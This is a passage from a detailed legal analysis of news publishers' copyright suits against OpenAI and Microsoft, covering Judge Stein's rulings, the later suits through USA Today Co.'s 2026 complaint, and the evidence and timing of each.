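The claims for distributing articles without CMI also failed against both companies. Judge Stein read section 1202(b)(3) as covering only copies that reproduce all or substantially all of a work. He reasoned that otherwise anyone who posted a few block quotations without a byline might be liable. Nearly all the recitations in the Times's long exhibit broke off mid-sentence. He said the Daily News examples had the same flaw, although those papers had alleged that Copilot displayed an entire Denver Post article about an eclipse. The Center alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had passed copies stripped of CMI to each other, relying mainly on a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that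 "we have the data". Judge Stein thought that, in context, Nadella was reassuring customers that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

### Summaries and fresh news

Judge Stein dismissed with prejudice the distinctive part of the Center's claim, which was that ChatGPT infringes by summarising its articles. The Center's examples were detailed summaries, often in bullet points. Courts test for infringement by looking for substantial similarity in the parts of a text that copyright protects, which excludes the facts. Stein held that the summaries were not similar enough as a matter of law.

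He was more receptive to novelists. In October 2025 he let book authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their copyrights, relying on two of its answers about George R.R. Martin's books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). The difference is probably because Martin invented his plots and characters, while copyright doesn't protect the facts in a news story. A newspaper's claim over outputs is therefore safer if it is based on copied wording.

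The Times and the Daily News papers had also tried to protect the value of fresh news with a New York unfair-competition claim. Federal copyright law displaces most state-law claims about copying, but leaves a narrow exception for "hot news". To use it, a publisher must show that its information is valuable because it is timely, that the defendant is free-riding on its reporting, and that the free-riding threatens the existence of its product. In the Second Circuit, free-riding essentially means selling someone else's news as one's own.

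This made the publishers' testing methods a problem, because their testers had usually asked for an article by its title or pasted in a quotation from it, so the user knew where the text came from. The chatbots mostly repeated the title in their answers too. Judge Stein dismissed the unfair competition claims with prejudice, including the Times's separate complaint about Wirecutter, its product-review site. Wirecutter's recommendations came from long testing and were not breaking news, and the chatbots had credited them to Wirecutter.

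The trademark dilution claim was more successful at first. The four Daily News papers that brought it had to show that their names were famous across the United States. Judge Stein accepted their evidence, which included more than a century of publication, national circulation and at least two Pulitzer Prizes each.

### The Ziff Davis opinion

The next news publisher whose claims Judge Stein ruled on was Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable, PCMag and IGN and sued only OpenAI. He issued his opinion on 15 December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). Ziff Davis had brought nine claims. OpenAI did not ask him to dismiss the first two, for infringement in training and in ChatGPT's answers, or the ninth, for dilution under Delaware law.

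Judge Stein let the third and sixth claims, for contributory infringement and removal of CMI, proceed for the reasons he had given in April. He dismissed the fourth, a state-law claim for unjust enrichment, which alleged that OpenAI had profited unfairly from the articles. He found that it was a copyright claim in substance, even though Ziff Davis described OpenAI's wrong as "use" rather than copying.

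The fifth claim was new to the news cases. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler ignored the robots.txt files on its websites, which tell crawlers which pages to avoid. It sued under section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Judge Stein compared robots.txt to a keep-off-the-grass sign. The claim failed on both control and circumvention because the file does not block crawlers, and a crawler that ignores it has not broken through anything. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. To use section 1201, publishers will probably need to show that a crawler got past a real barrier, such as a paywall or a password.

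Ziff Davis succeeded with its seventh claim, for distributing articles without CMI, where the earlier publishers had failed. It gave Judge Stein what had been missing in April:

- Its exhibits contained complete articles, some from ChatGPT's answers and some from a sample of WebText data that OpenAI had put on the website GitHub.
- OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of ChatGPT's answers to the user, and its GitHub licence let anyone copy and sell the data. Those terms helped Ziff Davis show distribution, which courts have taken to require a sale or transfer of ownership and more than a public display.

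OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers and experts had produced the ChatGPT examples. Judge Stein replied that if ChatGPT gave them complete articles, it had plausibly done the same for other people. The GitHub sample may be the stronger evidence, since OpenAI published it without anyone prompting a chatbot. OpenAI also argued that the claim over the sample was brought too late, but Judge Stein declined to consider that argument because OpenAI first raised it in its reply brief.

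Ziff Davis's eighth claim, for federal trademark dilution, covered seven brands but survived only for Mashable. Ziff Davis had described the other six as well known without alleging that the public recognised the trademarks themselves.

### The stay on newer models

Ziff Davis also complained about nine models that were outside the MDL at the time (GPT-5, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and six models in OpenAI's o series, from o1 to o4-mini). In the same opinion, Judge Stein granted OpenAI's request to stay, or pause, that part of the case. A judge considering a stay weighs the plaintiff's interest in a quick result against the interests of the defendant, the court, people outside the case and the public. Adding the nine models would have required more documents and witnesses and delayed a decision on the main copyright questions in all the cases.

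OpenAI had also asked the judge to pause the claim about distributing articles without CMI. He refused because most of the evidence would overlap with evidence for the removal claim, which was going ahead.

The stay left open whether OpenAI had infringed copyright in building the newer models, but the products before the court increasingly differed from the ones people were using. If a later publisher sued over GPT-5, OpenAI would probably ask for a similar stay.

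### How Cox ended the contributory claims

In April 2025 contributory infringement looked like one of the publishers' safer claims. They pleaded it mainly as a fallback, in case a court held users responsible for the copying in ChatGPT's answers. Judge Stein applied the Second Circuit's test, which required only that the defendants had reason to know of users' infringement and materially contributed to it. The publishers had provided pages of examples and cited press reports of people extracting copyrighted text, and the Times had warned the defendants directly.

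OpenAI and Microsoft relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision protecting Sony's video recorders because they had plenty of lawful uses. Judge Stein distinguished that case because Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, whereas a chatbot responds to every prompt, and because Sony had not built its recorders out of other people's programmes. He applied the same test to Ziff Davis that December, when the Supreme Court had yet to decide Cox, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) warned that the test might not survive that decision.

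After Cox, knowledge plus material contribution, the theory Judge Stein had approved, was no longer enough for contributory liability. The decision left only two grounds, inducement and tailored services. The Times later quoted a definition of a tailored service in a filing, as one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

On 11 June 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to rule that Cox barred four news companies' contributory claim by eliminating the theory they relied on, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The publishers did little to defend the claim over ChatGPT's users. Two weeks later, The Times offered to drop its fallback contributory claim against both defendants, along with its trademark dilution claim, in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (The New York Times, 2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's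 *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) had already called OpenAI's reading of Cox "quite strong".

The Times tried to save a different count, which accused Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's infringement. It asked to rewrite the count to fit Cox by alleging that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and had supplied services tailored to that purpose. It alleged that those services were mainly for downloading copyrighted works and giving OpenAI copies for training. The public version of the filing blanks out the supporting evidence, so outsiders cannot judge its strength. The Times argued that it had acted within three months of a change in the law and needed no further evidence from the defendants. Daily News (2026) and its sister papers made a matching request.

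Judge Stein denied both requests on 6 August 2026. MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026) quotes him as saying that the papers had not shown good cause for the changes "at this late stage of the litigations". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reproduces the conclusions of that order and a companion order for Ziff Davis. Stein dismissed with prejudice the contributory claims that the Times and the Daily News papers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over infringement by users, along with the papers' trademark dilution claims. The Center had already filed a new complaint without its contributory claim.

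The judge dismissed Ziff Davis's contributory and dilution claims with prejudice for the models already in the MDL, but without prejudice for the nine stayed models. Ziff Davis can raise the claims over those nine models again, although it would now have to satisfy Cox.

The quoted conclusions do not include the outcome of the Times's original count about Microsoft helping OpenAI, which also rested on material contribution. In a September brief against the book authors, Microsoft (2026) cited the August order as confirming that material contribution can no longer support a contributory claim. The judge refused the rewritten version of the count, so it is hard to see what could still support the original.

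The refusal was based on timing, and a publisher filing its first complaint after Cox does not need permission to plead inducement. It would have difficulty proving the claim, though, because examples of users getting articles out of ChatGPT would not on their own show that OpenAI encouraged infringement.

### An order about evidence

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running commentary on the company's website, says that lawyers for the plaintiffs had cited a key study without disclosing that they had paid for it. OpenAI filed a motion to strike on 23 September 2026. By its account, the court granted the motion on 6 October, two days before USA Today Co. sued, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. The order, as OpenAI describes it, removed a piece of evidence but left every claim in place. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,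 against New York Times*, cautions that the page is one side's statement in the case.

The table shows where each claim stood on 8 October 2026, while the summary judgment motions on fair use were still pending.

| Claim | Standing when USA Today Co. sued |
|---|---|
| Direct infringement in training | Alive. Judge Stein also refused to dismiss the claims over copying in 2019 and 2020 as too late |
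| Direct infringement in chatbot answers that copy wording | Alive |
| Direct infringement in summaries of news articles | Dismissed with prejudice in the Center's case |
| Vicarious infringement | Pleaded by the Times and the Daily News papers; not challenged in the April 2025 motions or covered by the August 2026 orders |
| Contributory infringement based on what users do | Dismissed with prejudice after Cox, except that Ziff Davis may replead for the nine stayed models |
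| Contributory infringement by Microsoft, for helping OpenAI | Rewritten version refused as too late; original version rests on a theory that Cox rejected |
| Removal of CMI, against OpenAI | Alive for the Daily News papers, the Center, The Intercept and Ziff Davis; dismissed for the Times (too little detail) and for Raw Story and AlterNet (no standing) |
| Removal of CMI, against Microsoft | Dismissed in all four suits that included it |
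| Distribution of articles without CMI | Alive for Ziff Davis, which had complete articles; dismissed for the Times, the Daily News papers, the Center and The Intercept |
| Circumvention of robots.txt | Dismissed in Ziff Davis's case |
| Unfair competition and unjust enrichment | Dismissed because federal copyright law displaces them |
| Trademark dilution | Dismissed with prejudice in August 2026, except that Ziff Davis may replead for the nine stayed models |

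## The later news suits, April 2025 to September 2026

News publishers filed five more suits against OpenAI between the first group of cases and the USA Today suit. Together they cover well over 400 titles, nearly 400 of them local papers whose owners sued jointly in one case.

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Titles | Defendants | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | Ziff Davis and three related companies | More than 45 brands | OpenAI | Klaris Law (inferred) |
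| 26 November 2025 | Nine regional newspapers | 9 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Rothwell Figg |
| 26 November 2025 | U.S. News & World Report | 1 | OpenAI | Rothwell Figg |
| 24 June 2026 | Richner Communications and 34 other companies | Nearly 400 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Platkin LLP |
| 4 September 2026 | The Seattle Times and Newsday | 2 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Klaris Law |

### Ziff Davis

Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in federal court in Delaware three weeks after the judicial panel had sent the existing cases to Manhattan. Ziff Davis's *Complaint* (2025) justified the choice of court on the ground that OpenAI's companies were registered in Delaware. The choice made little difference, since the case had reached Manhattan by 22 May. Ziff Davis's lawyers were almost certainly from Klaris Law, because Judge Stein named the firm's partner Lance Koonce as one of the MDL's lead counsel on 22 May, and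 the other firms he chose had filed the earlier news suits.

The company sued only OpenAI. It may have had a commercial reason not to sue Microsoft, because it licenses articles to Microsoft's news portal, MSN. A similar partnership had led Raw Story to leave Microsoft out of its own suit.

Much of what Ziff Davis publishes is laboratory testing of products such as laptops and mattresses, video game guides and medical advice, rather than conventional news. Readers often find this material through search engines. According to the complaint, these sent the company's sites 195 million visits in March 2025, compared with 167 million for The New York Times and 42 million for Gannett, now USA Today Co. Because Ziff Davis relies so heavily on search, it has more to lose than most publishers if chatbots answer readers' questions without their needing to visit its sites.

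Ziff Davis had also complained early, writing to OpenAI about its claims in February and May 2024. In August it asked to meet about a licence, and OpenAI declined. The letters help to show wilful infringement from 2024 onwards. They also show that Ziff Davis knew of the problem by February 2024, but it sued well within three years of that date.

The suit claimed copyright infringement, removal of copyright management information, unjust enrichment and trademark dilution. It also made a new claim, that OpenAI had circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files. Judge Stein dismissed that claim in December.

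### Two suits on one day

Rothwell Figg filed the next two suits on Wednesday, 26 November 2025. The plaintiffs in one were nine newspapers owned or managed by MediaNews Group, Alden Global Capital's newspaper company. Infrastructure Brief lists them as the San Diego Union-Tribune, the San Bernardino Sun and the Los Angeles Daily News in southern California; The Virginian-Pilot and the Daily Press in Virginia; the Daily Camera in Boulder; The Morning Call in Pennsylvania; the Hartford Courant; and the Boston Herald. Other Alden papers had sued 19 months earlier.

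The nine papers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of copying their work to train models that memorise and repeat it, which they said deprives them of readers, advertising and subscriptions. They asked for more than $10 billion, which they called "a pittance" beside the AI companies' earnings, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The suit seems to have added newspapers and copyrights to the Daily News case more than new legal ideas. Some of the nine may have been considered for that earlier suit. In the June 2026 version of the Daily News complaint, the lawyers say their eight clients serve Hartford, Allentown and Norfolk, among other places. None of the eight is based in those cities, but three of the nine are: the Courant, The Morning Call and The Virginian-Pilot.

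U.S. News & World Report, best known for ranking universities and hospitals, brought seven counts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News sues OpenAI for use of U.S. News rankings, articles* (2025) lists them:

- copyright infringement in training and in ChatGPT's answers;
- contributory infringement;
- removal of CMI;
- trademark infringement;
- trademark counterfeiting;
- false designation of origin and dilution under federal law;
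- dilution and injury to business reputation under New York law.

Columbia Journalism Review said this suit, too, was against both OpenAI and Microsoft, but the blog and the case title mention only OpenAI.

Trademark infringement and counterfeiting claims were new to the news cases. A dilution claim protects a famous name against damage to its distinctiveness or reputation, even if no customer is confused. An infringement claim depends on likely confusion about who made or approved a product, and counterfeiting means using a mark practically identical to a registered one. U.S. News probably brought these claims because its rankings are valuable largely for the name attached to them, and a chatbot that repeats a university's rank may be taking little that copyright protects.

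### Nearly 400 local papers

The Richner case is named after the publisher of the Long Island Herald. Its 35 plaintiffs operate in 33 states and range from the Ogden Newspapers, which has about 1,400 employees, to the publisher of The Rye Record, which has three. Their law firm, Platkin LLP, was new to the OpenAI litigation. Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general, signed Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026).

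The complaint has three counts. Five companies accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of direct and vicarious copyright infringement: the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Concord Publishing House, H.S. Gere & Sons, The New Mexican and Newspapers of New Hampshire. The other thirty plaintiffs are suing only OpenAI, and claim only that it removed their CMI.

Registration explains which publishers have infringement claims better than the amount of copying does. A consultant for the publishers searched C4, the filtered version of Common Crawl, and found more than 115 million tokens from their websites. Over half came from Ogden, which has no infringement claim, and only about 6% came from the five publishers that do. Most of the local papers are therefore suing as Raw Story and The Intercept did in 2024, though they can now rely on Judge Stein's ruling that a missing byline is a real injury.

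The lawyers also left out most of the claims that had already failed. They brought no CMI claim against Microsoft and no unfair-competition claim. They sued three months after Cox and did not plead contributory infringement. Ziff Davis and U.S. News, which both sued before Cox, had pleaded it. The local papers told the court that theirs was "not a case of first impression" and that the earlier suits had survived largely intact.

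Their evidence about ChatGPT's answers comes from tests in the earlier complaints of The New York Times, the Daily News papers, Ziff Davis and others. They allege that OpenAI has since withdrawn the models that failed those tests, and they ask the court to infer that the same models would have reproduced their articles too. This is plausible for a paper with millions of tokens in the training data, but much less so for the Standard Democrat of Sikeston, Missouri, with a circulation of about 1,000, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in that data.

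The evidence of removal is mixed. The publishers show that articles from the Long Island Herald and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette appear in C4 without headlines, bylines or copyright notices. But Google researchers built C4, so the missing bylines show how Google's software cleaned the pages. The publishers' claims about Dragnet and Newspaper are stronger, because OpenAI itself named those programs and Judge Stein has allowed similar claims based on them.

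The publishers also point to OpenAI's service terms, which promise to cover business customers if someone sues them over the output of its models. They treat this as evidence that OpenAI expected its customers to infringe, and so knew that removing bylines would make infringement easier. OpenAI could reply that it made the promise to reassure customers. The company also presents itself as a friend of the industry, saying on its website that it has worked with local and national news organisations since 2023.

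### The Seattle Times and Newsday

The Seattle Times and Newsday's *Complaint* (2026) is broader, with seven counts: direct infringement, vicarious infringement, removal of copyright management information, distribution of works without that information, and trademark dilution under federal, Washington and New York law. Like the local papers, the two newspapers did not claim contributory infringement.

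The Times, the Daily News papers, Ziff Davis and U.S. News had all claimed dilution before, but the claim under Washington law was new. The state-law claims may prove useful because federal law protects only names that the general public knows across the country, a test that six of Ziff Davis's seven brands failed. The Seattle Times needs to show fame only in Washington for its state claim, and Newsday can rely on having a distinctive name under New York law. But the complaint contains no example of a chatbot inventing a story and attributing it to either paper. The Daily News papers had given such examples, involving the infant lounger and the asthma research.

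The two papers ran their own tests of ChatGPT, and the strongest result involved an article from the Seattle Times's prize-winning coverage of the Boeing 737 Max. A prompt containing the article's headline and web address, but none of its body, produced 88 consecutive words of the article. This partly answers OpenAI's objection that the New York Times had pasted long excerpts into its prompts.

Newsday's four examples are weaker. Each is a sentence or two long, and in two of them the original and the model's version share the same stock explanation of why the labour department compares employment figures year over year. In one of those two, they share almost nothing else, since the original gives Long Island's total employment and the model's version gives the number of government jobs. A model has many chances to learn a sentence that a newspaper prints with every jobs report, and a court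 may see little creative expression in it to protect.

These excerpts also leave a gap in the distribution claim. The papers rely on OpenAI's terms of use, as Ziff Davis did, but Ziff Davis also had complete articles. The papers also accuse Microsoft of removing CMI, a claim that judges had dismissed in every earlier suit in which they ruled on it.

The complaint is otherwise more up to date than its predecessors. The papers list OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, including the nine that Judge Stein had set aside in Ziff Davis's case. They also describe OpenAI as a rival for advertising, because it had begun selling ads in ChatGPT and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. They cite figures showing that search traffic to mid-sized regional and city dailies fell about 47% between December 2024 and December 2025, compared with 22% for larger national publishers. Google's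 AI summaries may account for much of that fall, so the figures don't measure how many readers OpenAI took.

### The amended complaints

The older plaintiffs were revising their complaints during the same months. MLex's *New York Times proposes third amended complaint against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported that the main addition the New York Times proposed in June 2026 was an allegation about Microsoft's "services" for downloading copyrighted works. The Times told the court that the allegation came from the defendants' documents and from sworn testimony.

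The eight Daily News papers proposed matching changes, and OpenAI agreed on condition that the papers could not bring the dropped claims again, according to Daily News (2026). Because Judge Stein refused the new allegations on 6 August, the proposals only narrowed the cases.

The eight newspapers filed another amended complaint later that month. MLex's *Newspapers file amended US copyright claims against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) quotes its opening sentence, which matches the one in the June draft. This version probably only removed the claims the judge had dismissed, since it came two weeks after his refusal.

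### Why publishers were still suing in 2026

The Times had sued in December 2023, and nothing obvious stopped other newspapers from suing within months. Neither the Richner publishers nor The Seattle Times and Newsday explained their timing in their complaints, so their reasons can only be inferred from the rest of the complaints and the dates.

The three-year limit fits the dates best. Judge Stein had reasoned that OpenAI became a household name only when it released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Rothwell Figg, which represented publishers in the cases where he said so, filed its two later suits on 26 November 2025, four days before the third anniversary. Filing by then let the nine papers and U.S. News argue that they had no reason to suspect OpenAI more than three years before they sued. The timing could also be a coincidence.

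The publishers that sued in 2026 had missed that anniversary. The next obvious one was 27 December 2026, three years after the Times sued. The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that widely publicised litigation put OpenAI on notice of its wrongdoing from December 2023. OpenAI could reply that the same publicity also put every newspaper in the country on notice. A publisher that waited until 2027 would then struggle to claim that it had only just found out.

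Newsday may have faced an earlier deadline. Its current terms of service, which forbid the use of its articles to train AI, took effect on 12 October 2023. OpenAI could cite them as evidence that the paper already suspected AI developers of using its work. Newsday sued just over five weeks before the third anniversary of those terms. The two papers also write that OpenAI and Microsoft built their AI businesses "over less than three years", although elsewhere in the complaint they date ChatGPT's launch to November 2022. The phrase may be a mistake, or a lawyer may have chosen it with the time limit for suing in mind.

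The local papers come closest to addressing the problem directly. They allege that OpenAI's secrecy made it practically impossible to learn whether it had used their work, and that they discovered the truth only "years later", though they give no date. The discovery rule requires this kind of allegation. But they also describe their search for their articles in Common Crawl as "straightforward", and researchers had documented C4 publicly by 2021. OpenAI will presumably ask why nobody ran the search sooner. The Seattle Times faces a similar question, because its website ranked 221st in OpenAI's published list of the sites in WebText. Judge Stein said in April 2025 that copyright owners need not police the internet, but he was considering what publishers should have known before ChatGPT existed.

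Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the later suits would survive in part. Both groups of publishers allege that the copying continues, and each new infringement usually starts a new three-year period for suing. The limit mainly puts at risk their claims over the older training data, for which they have the most detailed evidence.

New evidence from the older cases is a weaker explanation, because the tests the local papers cite came from earlier complaints, some of which had been public for more than two years. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang did order OpenAI to produce 88 million records of its models' output from before it began filtering out protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Those records would be valuable to the local papers, which say they can no longer test the old models themselves. But the dispute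 over evidence was unresolved when they sued. Two weeks later, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

One allegation in the Seattle Times case may draw on newer evidence. The two papers allege, without citing a source, that Microsoft built special web crawlers for OpenAI. This resembles the public part of the New York Times's June filing about services for downloading copyrighted works. That filing could be the source of the allegation, and it may have encouraged the papers to include Microsoft, but it can't explain the Richner suit, which was filed a day earlier.

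The approaching fair use ruling is harder to assess because it gave publishers a reason to wait. If the older plaintiffs won, a new suit would become easier, and if they lost, a publisher that had waited would have saved its legal fees. Filing early did not guarantee quick progress either. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Judge Stein asked U.S. News and the nine newspapers why their cases should not pause until he had ruled. The Seattle Times and Newsday argue in their complaint that the copying was not fair use but do not mention the pending decision, and the local papers do not discuss fair use. Many publishers may therefore have waited until 2026 because of the ruling, but the three-year limit meant they could not wait much longer.

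OpenAI's planned initial public offering may also have influenced when the publishers sued. OpenAI filed for the offering confidentially in June 2026. A company preparing an offering has to tell investors about serious lawsuits, which could make it more willing to settle. Both groups of publishers mention the offering in their complaints, but only to show how much money OpenAI has made, so its influence on their timing is a guess.

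## The USA Today complaint, its claims and its 19 publications

USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, sued OpenAI five weeks after The Seattle Times and Newsday did. The company publishes the national daily USA Today and says it owns more than 200 local outlets. Its lawyers, Rothwell Figg, filed a 79-page complaint. This section relies on published accounts of the complaint, not the complaint itself. The most detailed account is from PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright disputes over AI, but even it omits details that will matter in court, such as the prompts that produced the chatbot answers the publishers collected.

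### Fourteen companies and nineteen newspapers

USA Today Co. and 13 affiliates are suing OpenAI. They accuse it of copying "hundreds of thousands" of articles from 19 newspapers, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI* (2026).

The suit has 14 plaintiffs for 19 papers because only the owner of a copyright can sue over it, and at least one plaintiff must own more than one paper. If the parent company owns none directly, the 13 affiliates own all 19 between them. Similarly, the Richner suit has 35 companies and nearly 400 titles. None of the accounts matches the 19 papers to their owners.

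They don't list all the papers either. PayAuthors names the Detroit Free Press, the Des Moines Register, Louisville's Courier Journal, the Arizona Republic and the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel as plaintiffs. It also says an exhibit contains articles from the Indianapolis Star and Nashville's Tennessean. Including USA Today, these are eight of the 19 publications.

The suit covers fewer than one in ten of the company's outlets, and nobody has reported why the company chose these 19. The most likely explanation is that their copyright registrations were in order, since registration also seems to have determined which of the Richner companies claimed infringement.

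The papers' size may also have been a factor. Each of the seven local papers named in the accounts is the main daily in its state's largest city, and such papers have more articles for a crawler to find. But people summarising a lawsuit tend to name the best-known papers, so the other 11 could be much smaller.

USA Today Co. could still add papers. Rothwell Figg sued for eight Alden newspapers in April 2024 and for nine more in November 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that lawyer Steven Lieberman represented both groups. Editor and Publisher calls USA Today Co. one of the largest publishers by footprint to sue OpenAI. That is a fair description of the company, but its suit covers far fewer titles than Richner's.

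### The three claims

PayAuthors lists three claims: copyright infringement, vicarious infringement and removal of copyright management information (CMI). The first is evidently a claim of direct infringement, since the complaint challenges OpenAI's own copying. It is the most important claim because it can cover the copies OpenAI made for training, the copies its systems fetch when a user asks a question, and the answers themselves.

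It is unclear from the accounts whose infringement the vicarious claim concerns. It could be infringement by ChatGPT's users, in case a court decides that a person who prompts the chatbot is the one who copies the article, or by OpenAI's own subsidiaries. OpenAI is a group of companies, and The Seattle Times and Newsday named nine of them in their complaint. USA Today Co. listed the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group, first in its case title. A parent organisation that did not train a model itself may still be liable if it profited from the copying and could have stopped it.

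If the claim concerns users, the publishers will have difficulty proving that OpenAI profited from the infringing answers in particular. Advertising in ChatGPT may help them, because revenue from an advertisement beside a copied article is easier to link to that answer than revenue from a monthly subscription.

For the claim about copyright management information (CMI), the publishers need to explain how OpenAI removed the bylines and copyright notices. Rothwell Figg did that successfully for the Daily News papers by naming the programs Dragnet and Newspaper, so the firm very likely named them again in the USA Today complaint.

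None of the accounts mentions a claim for distributing articles without CMI. Ziff Davis had kept such a claim in its case by producing complete articles. The reason for the omission may be that the USA Today exhibit contains only parts of articles, or that the chatbot's answers named the newspapers. Chatbots that search the web often cite their sources, and an answer that credits the Indianapolis Star would be weak evidence that an article was distributed without CMI.

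### Evidence about training

The publishers' most exact evidence is a count of 83,266 entries from usatoday.com that they allege were in WebText. That is nearly twice the number from the New York Daily News, more than half the total for all eight papers in the Daily News suit, and about five times the number of Mother Jones addresses that the Center for Investigative Reporting counted.

If the publishers' count comes from OpenAI's own list of the websites in WebText, as the Daily News papers' count did, OpenAI will find it very hard to deny that it copied a great deal from USA Today. But the 83,266 entries may not all be infringed works, because each entry is a web page, and some may be video pages or wire stories whose copyright belongs to the Associated Press. The figure covers only USA Today, and PayAuthors gives no count for the other 18 papers.

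OpenAI used WebText to train GPT-2, which never powered ChatGPT, so the publishers also have to connect their articles to later models. They allege that OpenAI trained GPT-3 and the models that followed on their work in Common Crawl and WebText2. The allegation is convincing for GPT-3, because OpenAI described that model's training data, which included Common Crawl pages selected partly for their resemblance to pages in WebText. USA Today's pages were in WebText, so its pages in Common Crawl had a good chance of being selected.

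The publishers have less evidence about later models, because OpenAI stopped describing its training data in that way. It may have reused the old datasets, since it would be odd to discard good text, but that is an inference. Evidence from the older cases could help. In July 2026 publishers in those cases argued, based on an OpenAI employee's testimony, that the company could have provided data they had been requesting for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Lieberman as accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and output logs for Daily News content for two years. If he is right, OpenAI could presumably run the same search for content from usatoday.com and the Detroit Free Press.

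The complaint also quotes a statement to the House of Lords, which PayAuthors attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". The statement supports the claim that OpenAI knowingly used protected work, but it does not identify whose work. OpenAI could also cite it to argue that a technology this useful needs fair use to exist. The publishers will answer that if the material is essential, OpenAI should pay for it.

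### Evidence about answers and retrieval

Exhibit B of the complaint contains answers from GPT-5.6, a 2026 model. The publishers say that in these answers the model retrieved and reproduced articles from the Indianapolis Star, the Detroit Free Press, the Tennessean and other papers.

This exhibit is weak evidence about training because it concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works just as well on articles that were never in the training data. The WebText count is no evidence of what GPT-5.6 outputs in 2026. The publishers need both kinds of evidence because a court could find the training lawful and the retrieved answers unlawful, or the reverse.

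The retrieved answers may be a greater legal risk to OpenAI than the training, because OpenAI has a better argument that training is transformative. An answer that gives an Indianapolis reader the Star's report on Indianapolis serves the same purpose as the Star. The Daily News papers had similar evidence when they printed Copilot's copy of a two-day-old Denver Post article, but Copilot was Microsoft's product, while the USA Today exhibit involves OpenAI's own model.

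How much it proves depends on details that the accounts do not give. The publishers have a straightforward claim if GPT-5.6 printed several paragraphs word for word, but if it restated the facts in different words, Judge Stein's ruling that ChatGPT's summaries of the Center's articles did not infringe would weaken their claim. The source of the text also matters, because papers in a chain often republish one another's stories and other websites copy them, so the page the model fetched may not have been the original. If the newspapers' sites had allowed OpenAI's search crawler, OpenAI might also argue that they had implicitly given permission.

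OpenAI will also say that such answers are rare. *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, according to filings in the older cases, 20 million chat logs contained 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one in 833,000. The publishers in those cases responded that their sites were crawled 1,500 times for every reader referred to them. Both figures can be true, because a chatbot could almost never copy an article exactly and still use publishers' pages constantly while sending few readers back. The number of verbatim reproductions matters more for an infringement claim, while the crawl ratio is relevant to harm to the publishers' market.

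The same distinction applies to the allegation that OpenAI trained its models to summarise articles instead of linking to them. Since the Center lost its claim over summaries, the USA Today publishers would struggle to win damages for the summaries themselves. They could still use the allegation to argue against fair use, by showing that OpenAI designed its product to keep readers who would otherwise visit a newspaper's site.

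### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had not responded to the allegations when PayAuthors published its summary on 17 October 2026, but its past replies suggest how it may respond. When the Daily News papers sued in 2024, a spokesperson said that OpenAI took "great care in our products and design process to support news organizations", as reported in The Star's *US newspapers sue OpenAI for copyright infringement over AI training* (2024). In court, OpenAI has defended training as fair use and blamed unusual prompts for answers containing copied text.

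OpenAI may need to adjust its defence about prompts. It made that defence about memorised text, which it called a rare bug. A model that fetches an article and prints it is not malfunctioning in the same way, because OpenAI built ChatGPT to search the web. OpenAI could argue instead that its safeguards normally limit what the model repeats from a page, and that the publishers' testers worked around them.

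### How the suit compares with the earlier ones

The table gives the claims as the publishers first filed them, including several that the judge has since dismissed.

| Suit | Titles | Defendants | Claims | Models in the allegations or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, December 2023 | 1, plus its review site Wirecutter | OpenAI and Microsoft | Direct, vicarious and contributory infringement; CMI; unfair competition; trademark dilution | GPT-4 in the main tests |
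| Daily News, April 2024 | 8 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Direct, vicarious and contributory infringement; CMI removal and distribution; unfair competition; trademark dilution | GPT-3's training mix; GPT-4 Turbo |
| Ziff Davis, April 2025 | More than 45 brands | OpenAI | Direct and contributory infringement; CMI removal and distribution; circumvention of robots.txt; unjust enrichment; trademark dilution | Includes GPT-5 and eight other models for which the case is on hold |
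| Richner, June 2026 | Nearly 400 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Direct and vicarious infringement, for five companies; CMI removal | Older models, using tests from earlier complaints |
| The Seattle Times and Newsday, September 2026 | 2 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Direct and vicarious infringement; CMI removal and distribution; trademark dilution | GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra |
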